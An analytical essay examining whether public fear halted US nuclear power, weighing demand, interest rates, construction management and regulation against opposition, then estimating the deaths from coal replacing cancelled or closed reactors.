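The anti-nuclear accusation depends on the claim that campaigners frightened the public and that the resulting restrictions stopped the United States from building reactors. American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and none after 1978. Orders had collapsed several years before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and before most of the large protests, so fear is unlikely to have been the main cause. Fear probably mattered more later, when utilities were deciding whether to finish the reactors they had begun and whether to order more.

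### Orders and cancellations

The counts below come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a compilation of official US energy statistics.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1970 | 117 | 0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
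| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 |
| Total | 259 | 124 |

Utilities cancelled 53 reactors before 1979 and 71 from 1979 on, so at least 43% of the cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. They eventually cancelled all 41 reactors ordered after 1973, which means the last order in that era to produce a working American reactor came more than five years before the accident.

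Utilities kept building reactors long after they stopped ordering them. The number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990 as utilities finished the reactors they had started, and nuclear power's share of American electricity grew from 11% to 19%. But according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, nobody began building a new reactor between 1977 and 2013.

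### Slower growth in demand

For decades before 1973, Americans' electricity use grew by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years. Utilities ordered reactors expecting this growth to continue, but it slowed. *United States of America*, a country profile by the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts consumption at 1,392 terawatt-hours in 1970 and 2,094 in 1980, a rise of about 4% a year. In the 1980s growth slowed further, to about 3%.

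If electricity consumption had kept growing at 7% a year, Americans would have used about 640 terawatt-hours more in 1980 than they did. Supplying this would have taken about 130 large reactors running at the rate American reactors did that year, slightly more than the number utilities cancelled. The two numbers are close partly by coincidence, since coal would have supplied much of the extra electricity, but the comparison gives an idea of how far off the forecasts were.

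The utilities reacted within months, before any American power reactor had had a major accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes a government report on the second half of 1974, when worsening finances and lower forecasts led utilities to defer about half of all nuclear projects. The deferrals affected 70 reactor contracts, and utilities also cancelled nine units.

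The most detailed evidence on why utilities cancelled reactors is the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study of 100 reactors cancelled by the end of 1982. Lower demand forecasts caused or contributed to about half of the cancellations. Even the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility that didn't have the private companies' difficulty in raising money, could not justify finishing at least four of its reactors because its new forecasts put the need for them too far in the future.

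From 1972 to 1982, utilities cancelled nearly 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity but only about 23,000 megawatts of plants burning coal, oil or gas. Slower growth in electricity demand doesn't explain this difference.

### Interest rates

Reactor construction stalled partly because a reactor costs a great deal and takes years to build before it earns anything. In the early 1960s, investor-owned utilities raised 30% of their new capital from outside investors, but by about 1980 they needed to raise more than half this way. Their shares had fallen below book value, so selling more hurt existing shareholders. According to the Energy Information Administration, these utilities cited trouble raising capital as the only cause of five reactor cancellations and a contributing cause of 39 more.

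If a utility borrows an amount C evenly over T years to build a reactor, at a continuously compounded interest rate r, it owes C × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT) when it finishes. At 6% over six years, interest adds 20% to the cost. Doubling either the interest rate or the construction time raises this to 46%, and doubling both raises it to 124%. Part of a high interest rate only compensates lenders for inflation, so the real burden was lighter than these figures suggest. Still, a year's delay added much more to the cost when interest rates were high, whoever caused the delay.

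Interest rates peaked in the early 1980s, too late to explain the fall in orders but in time to encourage the cancellations of 1980 to 1982. Credit had also been tight in 1974.

### Construction and its management

Some utilities managed construction poorly. In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, started five reactors of similar but not standardized design, with different crews assembling parts from different suppliers. According to an essay on American industry by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the project had large cost overruns and long delays, and only one reactor was finished. The group stopped work on another after spending $2.1 billion and completing 60% of it, according to a 1984 report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress.

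A Florida utility, by contrast, finished its St. Lucie 2 reactor in six years at about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, although the Three Mile Island accident happened during construction. The cost figure comes from *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. Both builders had the same federal regulator, so regulation alone can't explain such different results.

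*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., *Joule*, 2020) is the closest study of what drove costs. Across 107 American plants, the average cost of a plant more than doubled each time the industry doubled its total capacity. Engineers usually expect costs to fall as builders learn from repetition. Averages could have hidden savings on particular models, so the study also examined the four most common standard designs separately. Costs rose for all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

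One study broke the cost of a Westinghouse reactor design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. A 1988 government cost database offered several explanations for the rise in indirect costs: new safety rules, utilities' reactions to them, work that crews had to redo, inflexible quality checks and low morale. Most of these are at least partly about regulation, but the list gives no figures for how much each contributed.

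To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, a steel and concrete shell meant to keep radioactive material from escaping. Its design did not change between 1976 and 1987, but workers installed about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. The steepest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island. Productivity also fell in the rest of the construction industry, but five to six times more slowly. In a survey cited in the study, skilled workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management. A lack of materials and tools accounted for 27% of the lost time.

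### Safety rules

Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the rise in the containment building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interfering directly with the work. This is the best available estimate of what regulation cost, but the model covers only 3 to 4% of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. The estimate is also closer to a minimum for that building, because the researchers count quality-assurance programmes, which companies developed in response to new rules, separately as research and development. They also acknowledge that regulation may have contributed to low morale.

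Rules were most expensive when they changed during construction. Engineers had to redesign finished parts of a plant, and crews had to tear them out and wait for new drawings. Utilities told the Energy Information Administration's researchers that changing rules, licensing delays and uncertainty about future standards had contributed to 37 of the 100 cancellations. They never named regulation as the only cause, and the researchers agreed that it was not sufficient by itself. Regulation could lengthen a project and raise its cost until coal looked cheaper, and utilities cited the loss of a cost advantage in 18 cancellations.

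Utilities had an interest in blaming the government for their losses, so 37 may be too high. But it could also be too low, because some utilities that blamed their finances might have run short of money after earlier delays over safety.

Some costly safety rules addressed real problems rather than exaggerated fears. According to the same study, fifteen years of operating reactors had revealed many unforeseen problems that needed correction. In March 1975, for example, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to cables, which disabled several safety systems. The government tightened its fire rules as a result. Campaigners were therefore not responsible for all the costs of regulation, since a sensible regulator would have made rules like this one anyway.

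### Were rising costs inevitable?

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Earlier studies had concentrated on the United States and France, so the paper used data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose much faster in the United States than in most of the other countries, and fell continuously in South Korea. The finding bears on how much campaigners mattered, because if reactors were bound to become more expensive, campaigners at most hastened a stall that would have happened anyway.

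Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, raised four main objections:

- Lovering and her co-authors used *overnight costs*, which leave out interest, as if a utility could build a reactor in one night. This hides much of the price of slow construction.
- Their French data came from an audit that left out €10 billion of engineering and other costs and cut the interest bill from €23 billion to €13 billion. Koomey and his colleagues put the full cost of the French programme at €106 billion, against €73 billion in the data used.
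- The South Korean figures came from the national utility, and nobody had audited them independently.
- Some early declines in cost came from small demonstration plants and from reactors that manufacturers sold under all-inclusive contracts between 1964 and 1967. Neither says much about large reactors built after 1970.

Their point about interest is right for what a reactor costs its owner, but it matters less for whether reactors became harder to build, which overnight costs are meant to measure. They also complained that the data were secret, but the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download.

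The two sides also read the same graphs differently. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* calls costs outside the United States "fairly stable", naming France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India. Koomey and colleagues point out that costs in West Germany, Canada and India rose in the modern era, and that only South Korea's clearly fell. Yet they agree with Lovering and colleagues that there is no single worldwide trend and that each country's institutions shaped its costs. Rising costs were therefore common but not inevitable, and the United States was an extreme case. American politics could explain the difference, but so could the country's many separate utilities, each of which ordered its own version of a plant.

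### How opponents had an effect

Campaigners won their most important legal victory in July 1971. A citizens' group had objected to a plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, partly because its cooling water would warm Chesapeake Bay. A new law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and licensed reactors, had told its licensing boards that they need not consider environmental questions unless somebody raised them. It had also told them to accept other agencies' standards on matters such as water quality. A federal appeals court ruled that the commission itself had to weigh the environmental harm from every plant.

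The commission slowed its licensing while it rewrote its rules. It issued ten construction permits in 1970, but only four in 1971 and eight in 1972. Utilities still ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and a record 42 in 1973, and the Calvert Cliffs plant opened in 1975. The ruling made later plants slower to license and gave opponents more to argue about. The case was largely about official procedure and the warm water the plant would discharge, so the ruling wasn't simply a product of nuclear fear.

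A utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, and members of the public could challenge both at hearings. In national hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, exposed doubts among the government's own experts, and the commission then tightened its rules. The length of a licensing case is poor evidence of how much delay opponents caused, because utilities often slowed projects themselves when they were short of money or customers.

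State governments could block new reactors. In 1976 California barred new nuclear sites until the problems of reprocessing fuel and disposing of waste had been solved, and several other states passed laws restricting where utilities could build. But California's voters rejected a much stricter ballot measure that same year by about two to one. The Energy Information Administration found that state authorities had forced the cancellation of six reactors by the end of 1982. The authorities refused some of these because of low demand or high cost, and where the reason was political, the pressure could come from coal interests as well as environmentalists.

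The clearest victory for opponents was at Shoreham, on Long Island in New York. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 and expected it to cost about $75 million. Local opponents fought it in licensing hearings that began in 1970, and the company got its construction permit in 1973. After Three Mile Island, federal regulators required an approved evacuation plan before a reactor could open. In February 1983 Suffolk County decided that a safe evacuation of the area was impossible, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

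The company finished building the plant anyway and ran it briefly at low power. Shoreham received its full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed to give the plant up. According to the Energy Information Administration, it closed two months later without ever supplying electricity commercially. The plant had cost about $6 billion, most of which the company's customers paid.

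Opponents used a rule adopted after a real accident to stop a completed reactor, as the anti-nuclear accusation describes. But they didn't cause most of its $6 billion cost. The plant's cost rose about eightyfold between 1966 and 1989, while consumer prices roughly quadrupled. The company had enlarged the design and managed the work poorly, and the estimate had already passed $2 billion when the county refused to cooperate. New York's utility regulator later found that mismanagement had wasted more than $1 billion.

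Opponents also had some success at Seabrook in New Hampshire. The first reactor started up in 1990, but the plant's main owner had gone bankrupt two years earlier, and the partners had abandoned a second reactor on the site.

### France, Germany and South Korea

France decided in 1974 to build reactors on a huge scale, and eventually got about three-quarters of its electricity from them. Many French people worried about the dangers. Tens of thousands marched against a reactor at Creys-Malville in 1977, and one protester died there. A new government cancelled a plant in Brittany in 1981. But a single state-owned utility ordered a few standard designs, and opponents had no equivalent of the American hearings in which to contest them. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research suggesting that costs fell when the same French firm repeated a design. More recently, France's Flamanville 3 reactor ran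 far over budget and schedule.

In West Germany, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in February 1975, and the reactor was never built. At Brokdorf, near Hamburg, courts halted work for several years, but the reactor opened in 1986. Germany later went much further than the United States by closing working reactors. A 2002 law limited how long they could run, the government sped up the closures after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the last three shut in April 2023. Politics and public fear explain these closures far better than construction costs do, since the plants had been built decades earlier.

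South Korea imported large foreign reactors before developing its own design, so it skipped the costly experimental stage. According to the Breakthrough Institute, one company designs, builds, owns and operates all its plants. Until 1987, an authoritarian government left opponents little room to object. South Korea's low costs may also reflect looser supervision. In 2012 and 2013, investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts.

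These comparisons suggest that public fear stops reactors mainly where opponents can act through hearings, courts or elections. They can't show how many reactors the United States would have built if opponents had lacked these channels. France and South Korea also had little fuel of their own, strong central planning and fewer utilities to coordinate, and any of these might matter more than the weakness of their protest movements.

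A reader of Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, proposed another version of the test, arguing that if American regulators were the main obstacle, companies would have built cheap reactors just across the Mexican border and sold the power to the United States. Another comment quotes a 1992 reply by the economist Gordon MacKerron that once the country that developed a reactor demands higher safety standards, other countries find it hard to defend lower ones. If he is right, American rules also raised costs abroad, and international comparisons understate the harm those rules did.

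### Two popular explanations

The most common version of the story is that campaigners halted American nuclear power, as Flanakin's column says. The a16z essay says that after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, "environmentalists and regulators stepped in". Noah Smith writes in *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* that many technologists see the failure to build reactors as the original story of "progress versus activism". He wishes the United States had built many more reactors in the 1980s and 1990s.

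This version is partly true, as Shoreham shows, but the dates don't support it as a general account. Environmentalists and regulators were active well before Three Mile Island, and utilities ordered more reactors than ever in the two years after Calvert Cliffs. Utilities stopped ordering reactors when demand and finances worsened. This version also leaves out the failures of builders like the Washington utilities, which a16z itself describes.

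Prosser (2026), in *AI, "Humanity", and Dr. Manhattan Syndrome*, blames accidents instead. His main subject is how AI companies talk to the public, and he argues that nuclear companies had spent two decades talking over people's heads and so lacked public trust when a crisis came. But he adds, "The communications failures didn't kill nuclear power. The disasters did." Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quoted the passage with approval.

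Prosser says that utilities cancelled over a hundred planned reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Official figures show at most 71 cancellations from 1979 on, with at most nine after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 could not have caused the 53 cancellations before that year or the fall in orders after 1973. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* makes a similar mistake in saying that the United States stopped building reactors because of the costs that followed Three Mile Island.

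The accident still did serious damage. Regulators stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and began requiring evacuation plans, a requirement that later doomed Shoreham. About a third of the eventual American fleet was under construction at the time, and costs for those plants rose sharply. Koomey and colleagues, who warn against exaggerating the accident's importance, accept that it increased costs through new rules and longer construction. Prosser's point about trust is also plausible, since the accident would probably have created fewer political obstacles if people had trusted the industry.

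### How much of the decline was due to fear

Official reports from the time give several causes, and public opposition is more prominent in the later ones. The government report on 1974 cited finances and demand. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), added slow regulation and doubts about whether nuclear power was acceptable. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment listed "growing public opposition" alongside uncertain demand, high capital costs, operating problems and increasing regulation, as quoted in the blog post *Office of Technology Assessment on Nuclear Power* (2008). By 1989 GAO attributed the lack of new plans to just two causes, higher costs and strong public opposition.

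Public fear of nuclear power probably did less to cause the collapse in reactor orders than to prevent a recovery. It seems to have had little effect on orders between 1973 and 1975. It could have had a large effect in the late 1980s, when utilities ordered no reactors, but utilities that had just lost billions on unfinished plants already had reason enough not to try again.

The 1983 study allows a rough estimate of how many of the 100 cancellations were due to exaggerated public fear, assuming that demand, interest rates and builders would have been the same without it. The share is 6% if only the six reactors that states refused would have been built, and 43% if the 37 reactors cancelled partly because of regulation would also have been built. Both extremes are unlikely. Some states had economic reasons to refuse, many of the 37 reactors also faced weak demand or a shortage of money, and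 many safety rules addressed real defects.

A reasonable central guess is that fear accounts for about a fifth of American reactor cancellations up to 1982, though a tenth or a third would also be defensible. The calculation relies on the utilities' own explanations and leaves out reactors that nobody ordered. It also treats the causes as separable, although opposition added most to costs when interest rates were high and construction was already late.

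## How dangerous nuclear power was and what its decline cost

If exaggerated fear caused about a fifth of American reactor cancellations, it probably led to more deaths, because coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. The number of deaths depends mainly on which energy sources were used in place of the cancelled reactors.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

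Researchers compare energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours. The table uses two widely cited sets of rates, one from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* and one from Kharecha and Hansen's *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013).

| Energy source | Deaths per TWh, Our World in Data | Deaths per TWh, Kharecha and Hansen (range) |
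|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 28.7 (7.2–114) |
| Oil | 18 | not given |
| Gas | 3 | 2.8 (0.7–11.2) |
| Hydropower | 1 | not given |
| Wind | 0.04 | not given |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 0.074 |
| Solar | 0.02 | not given |

The two columns agree on coal and gas partly because both use a 2007 article in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated how much pollution European power stations emit and how many early deaths it causes, then added deaths from accidents at every stage from mining onwards. The rates leave out climate change.

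The rates for the safest sources come from different methods. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) bases its wind and solar rates on a database of accidents, and its nuclear rate on its own estimate from the death tolls of Chernobyl and Fukushima. Kharecha and Hansen's nuclear rate comes from the *Lancet* article and includes deaths at work and modelled cancers. The gaps between nuclear, wind and solar power are therefore too small to mean much, but coal's death rate is far higher than any of theirs.

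An average can also depend heavily on one disaster. Hydropower's death rate comes largely from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China, which killed more than 170,000 people, according to Canary Media's *Chart*. Dams would have seemed much safer in 1974. A nuclear accident worse than Chernobyl could similarly raise nuclear power's death rate.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Estimates of the deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident run from 43 to nearly a million. They differ mostly in whom they count and whether they include deaths that nobody can trace to an individual:

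- *43 deaths.* Kharecha and Hansen take this from the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, which counted only deaths conclusively due to radiation by 2006. Of the dead, 28 were plant staff or emergency workers and 15 had thyroid cancer.
- *Up to 4,000.* In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected this many eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposure.
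- *About 9,000.* The World Health Organization added people in less contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.
- *16,000.* The epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis and her colleagues projected cancer deaths across Europe up to 2065, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000.
- *About 93,000.* Greenpeace published this figure for fatal cancers in 2006, relying partly on Belarusian cancer statistics.
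- *985,000.* Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions and blamed radiation for most of the difference. Reviewers objected that poverty, alcohol and the collapse of Soviet health care could explain much of it.

Even the largest of these figures doesn't make nuclear power as deadly as coal. Kharecha and Hansen's numbers imply that the world's reactors generated about 66,000 TWh between 1971 and 2009. Spread over that output, 16,000 deaths would add 0.24 deaths per TWh, and 93,000 would add 1.4. Yablokov's figure would add 15, putting nuclear above gas but still well below coal.

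Radiation from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan killed few people, if any. Japan's government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to it. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a newspaper's count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015.

The evacuation deaths are hard to classify. Nobody would have had to leave without a meltdown, so the deaths belong in the accident's toll. But if officials moved frail people from places where the radiation was less dangerous than the journey, some of the deaths also resulted from excessive fear. Critics of nuclear power and critics of the anti-nuclear movement can each cite these deaths, but a comparison of the two harms should count them only once.

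### The linear no-threshold model

Most of the larger projections rely on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that the harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small. In its simplest form, the model estimates extra deaths by multiplying the risk of death per unit of dose by the average dose and the number of people exposed.

A common estimate of the risk of fatal cancer is about 5% per sievert, a unit of radiation dose. If 10,000 people each receive 100 millisieverts (0.1 sieverts), the model predicts 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 50 deaths. It also predicts 50 deaths if a million people each receive one millisievert, which is less than most people get from natural sources in a year.

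Nobody could detect those 50 deaths in the larger group, because about 200,000 of the million would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone would typically move that number by about 400. It is therefore hard to tell from studies of people exposed to low doses whether the model is right.

Supporters of the model point out that cancer rates among survivors of the atomic bombs rise roughly in proportion to dose. Richardson and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found that cancer deaths also rose with dose, even among workers who had received less than 100 milligrays (roughly 100 millisieverts) in total. Sceptics reply that cells repair damaged DNA, and that a dose spread over time may do less harm than the same dose received all at once. Kharecha and Hansen cite laboratory evidence for this and suspect that the model overstates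 deaths from nuclear accidents.

But they push the point too far. They call 100 millisieverts a "generally accepted" threshold for fatal disease, but it is better described as the level below which harm is hard to detect. They also suggest that their estimate of 4,900 deaths from nuclear power worldwide could be about a hundred times too high, since investigators have confirmed only 43 deaths from radiation. But about a quarter of the 4,900 deaths were from workplace accidents, which don't depend on the radiation model.

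Estimates for coal depend on similar extrapolation. Epidemiologists infer deaths from air pollution statistically, usually by assuming that harm rises in proportion to exposure. It is therefore inconsistent to compare only confirmed deaths from radiation with modelled deaths from coal. When both are modelled, nuclear power still has a far lower death rate, at 0.074 per TWh against 28.7 for coal.

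Regulators use the linear model because it is simple and cautious. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider it. The UN committee advises against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to predict deaths, so campaigners who do this to produce frightening totals are misusing the model. But they didn't invent it, and someone who accepts it may honestly disagree that low doses are harmless.

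### Deaths that working reactors prevented

Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 by displacing fossil fuels. They assumed that without reactors, countries would have generated the same amount of electricity, all from coal and gas. They replaced reactors that ran at more than 65% of capacity with coal and the rest with gas, so coal supplied about 95% of the replacement electricity. They then multiplied the output from each fuel by its death rate and subtracted the deaths from nuclear power itself.

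Kharecha and Hansen's death rates are uncertain by a factor of about four either way, so the total could be below half a million or above seven million. The assumed replacement fuel affects the total even more. If gas had replaced all 66,000 TWh of nuclear electricity, the same rates would give about 180,000 deaths. Kharecha and Hansen argue that coal is the better assumption because coal plants were similar to nuclear plants in size and use, and because suitable, efficient gas plants became available only in the early 1990s. This argument is persuasive for Germany and the United States, but less so for Japan and France, which burned a lot of oil in the early 1970s.

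When the energy scholar Benjamin Sovacool and his colleagues criticized their paper, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) denied in their *Response to comment* that they had treated nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels or picked the worst estimates for coal. They were right that their original paper gives full ranges. They also warned there that their forecasts of 420,000 to 7.04 million deaths prevented between 2010 and 2050 are upper limits, because renewables could replace some of the reactors.

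The 1.84 million figure counts lives saved by reactors that operated, so it measures the benefit of nuclear power where people built it. It is a poor measure of the harm done by anti-nuclear fear, because estimating that harm requires knowing how many more reactors there would have been, or how much longer existing ones would have run, without that fear.

### Germany's closures

Germany provides better evidence because it closed working reactors. In 2011, within months of the Fukushima accident, the government permanently shut eight of the country's seventeen reactors.

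Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimate in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* that the closures cost society €3–8 billion a year. Most of this is the value placed on early deaths from air pollution. As Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*, the three economists trained an algorithm on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, renewable output and the limits of the grid. They then compared its predictions with and without the closures.

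The economists found that coal plants and imports replaced most of Germany's lost nuclear output, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. Germany built wind and solar farms quickly, but they could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open.

Many people still quote an earlier, higher estimate of $12 billion a year, from a 2020 working paper of the same name by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) reports that the working paper attributed 1,100 deaths a year to the loss of 53 TWh of nuclear electricity. That is 21 deaths per TWh, close to the standard rate for coal, but the economists later lowered their estimate of the total cost, so 1,100 may be too high.

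The benefits of closing the reactors seem much smaller. The Toulouse School of Economics cites estimates of about $3 per megawatt-hour for avoided accidents and waste, or less than $200 million a year, which is less than a tenth of even €3 billion. The estimate depends on how likely a serious accident is, so someone who thinks German reactors were many times more dangerous than engineers believed could still defend closing them.

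Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026) give a far larger total of 24,500 deaths in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, a report from WePlanet and the Anthropocene Institute, which both support nuclear power. The estimate assumes that Germany would have kept generating as much nuclear electricity each year as it did in 2010, which puts the loss at 1,086 TWh by March 2026. It also assumes that coal replaced 98% of that electricity until 2023, and that gas has replaced a growing share since.

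The order of magnitude is plausible for fifteen years, but both assumptions push the figure up. Some of the reactors would have closed anyway because of age, and Jarvis and his co-authors found that imports replaced much of the lost output. Núñez-Mujica and colleagues also claim that the toll is six times "even the most pessimistic estimates" for Chernobyl. This is true only if the most pessimistic estimate is about 4,000 deaths, which is one of the lower projections.

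### Japan's shutdowns

Japan stopped all of its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident and imported more fossil fuel to replace their output. Electricity became more expensive, and most Japanese homes use it for heating, so people may have died because they heated their homes less. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi studied this danger, which is less obvious than air pollution.

Before the accident, some regions got over 40% of their electricity from reactors and others almost none, so prices afterward rose by different amounts. Neidell and colleagues used these differences to study 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. They found that when prices rose by 10%, households cut their electricity use by about 3%, and that freezing weather killed more people when electricity cost more. They found no such effect in mild weather, as one would expect if reduced heating was the cause.

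They estimate that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, and extending the result to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths. Their claim that the shutdowns killed more people than the accident relies on this national figure. Their direct estimate of 1,280 is slightly below the 1,362 deaths from radiation and evacuation that they cite.

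The national figure may be too high because fuel prices were rising anyway. Electricity prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. On the other hand, the study leaves out any deaths from the extra pollution.

This result doesn't apply to reactors that nobody built. Closing an existing reactor tends to raise electricity prices because it is cheap to run, but a new one is expensive to build, and customers usually cover that cost. An American utility that finished an overpriced reactor in 1985 could have made heating less affordable.

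### From missing electricity to extra deaths

A rough calculation for the United States shows how much the assumptions matter. If E is the electricity that reactors would have generated, r the death rate of whatever replaced them and n the death rate of nuclear power, then:

extra deaths = E × (r − n)

The assumptions are as follows:

1. Utilities cancelled about 110 gigawatts of nuclear capacity from 1972 to 1982, and exaggerated fear accounts for a fifth of it, or 22 gigawatts.
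2. The reactors would have run for 30 years, from about 1985 to 2015, at 70% of full power.
3. Americans would have used the same amount of electricity either way.
4. Our World in Data's death rates applied throughout: 25 per TWh for coal, 3 for gas and about 0.03 for nuclear, wind and solar power.

At a capacity factor of 0.7, the missing 22 gigawatts of reactors would have generated about 135 TWh a year, or roughly 4,050 TWh over 30 years. If coal replaced all of it, at 24.97 extra deaths per TWh, there would be about 101,000 extra deaths. The table also covers other fuels and other assumptions about how much fear mattered.

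| What replaced the reactors | Fear caused a tenth of cancellations | A fifth | A third | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 51,000 | 101,000 | 168,000 | 505,000 |
| Half coal, half gas | 28,000 | 57,000 | 94,000 | 283,000 |
| Gas | 6,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Wind and solar | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Coal is the most realistic replacement for nuclear power in the early years. Neidell and colleagues cite research on the Tennessee Valley, where coal plants ran more after reactors shut down in the 1980s. Gas became more important later, and wind and solar power barely existed for most of the period.

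The death rate for coal is probably too high for the later years, because American plants became cleaner. Henneman and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) attributed about 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to pollution from coal plants. That is roughly 13 deaths per TWh, and most of them came before 2008.

The total therefore seems most likely to be in the tens of thousands, though it could exceed 100,000. This estimate omits reactors that utilities never ordered, which would raise it, and the climate benefits of nuclear power. It also omits the cost of building the reactors, money that could have saved lives in other ways.

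### What the death rates leave out

Critics of nuclear power had reasons for concern that deaths per TWh do not capture, including waste. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel, so utilities store it in pools and casks at their plants. There is no good evidence that this storage has killed members of the public, but some of the material will stay dangerous for thousands of years, and today's death rates can't include deaths from future leaks.

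Weapons proliferation could matter far more. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Civilian nuclear programmes can give a country trained staff, materials and an excuse for acquiring them. Kharecha and Hansen left proliferation deaths out of their estimate because they could not meaningfully quantify them. One bomb dropped on a large city could kill more people than the 101,000 calculated above, so even a small increase in the chance of such an attack would be important. But this is mainly an argument against exporting nuclear technology. Another power station in Ohio would have done little to spread weapons, since the United States already had thousands of them.

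The critics also had grounds to distrust official assurances about accidents. In 1965, researchers working for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could kill 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the estimate, which became public only in 1973. People who call AI developers doubt merchants accuse them of similar conduct, but in this case a government agency was responsible.

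In 1975, a government-sponsored study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated that an average reactor would suffer a core meltdown about once in 20,000 years. The Three Mile Island reactor partly melted in 1979, when American power reactors had operated for fewer than 1,000 years in total. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a meltdown by then was below 5%. One accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that the critics were closer to the truth about how often reactors would fail. The plant's containment kept nearly all the radioactive material inside, so the critics were less accurate about the consequences.

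### Whether opposition made reactors safer

Defenders of the anti-nuclear movement can argue that reactors have a good safety record partly because people worried about them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, for example, helped win stricter cooling rules. Congress also split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly in response to complaints that one agency should not both promote and police reactors. If such pressure prevented accidents, the low death toll doesn't show that the critics were wrong to apply it.

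Events abroad give this argument some support. Soviet citizens could not openly challenge their nuclear industry. The Chernobyl reactor had no full containment building, and officials had hidden design flaws from its operators. In Japan, the owner of the Fukushima plant calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but didn't raise the plant's defences in time. More outside scrutiny might have helped in both cases.

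Opposition was only one reason reactors were safe, though. American engineers were putting reactors inside containment buildings in the 1950s, before there was a large protest movement. Accidents led to many reforms, and utilities had a financial incentive to protect plants worth billions. France has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, even though its protesters had much less influence than American ones.

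The argument also can't justify blocking reactors where coal was the alternative. Even if critics made reactors ten times safer, which is a generous assumption, nuclear power without them would have caused between 0.3 and 0.7 deaths per TWh, still fewer than gas and far fewer than coal. Campaigners who won better cooling systems probably saved lives, but stopping a finished plant like Shoreham from replacing fossil fuels probably led to some deaths.

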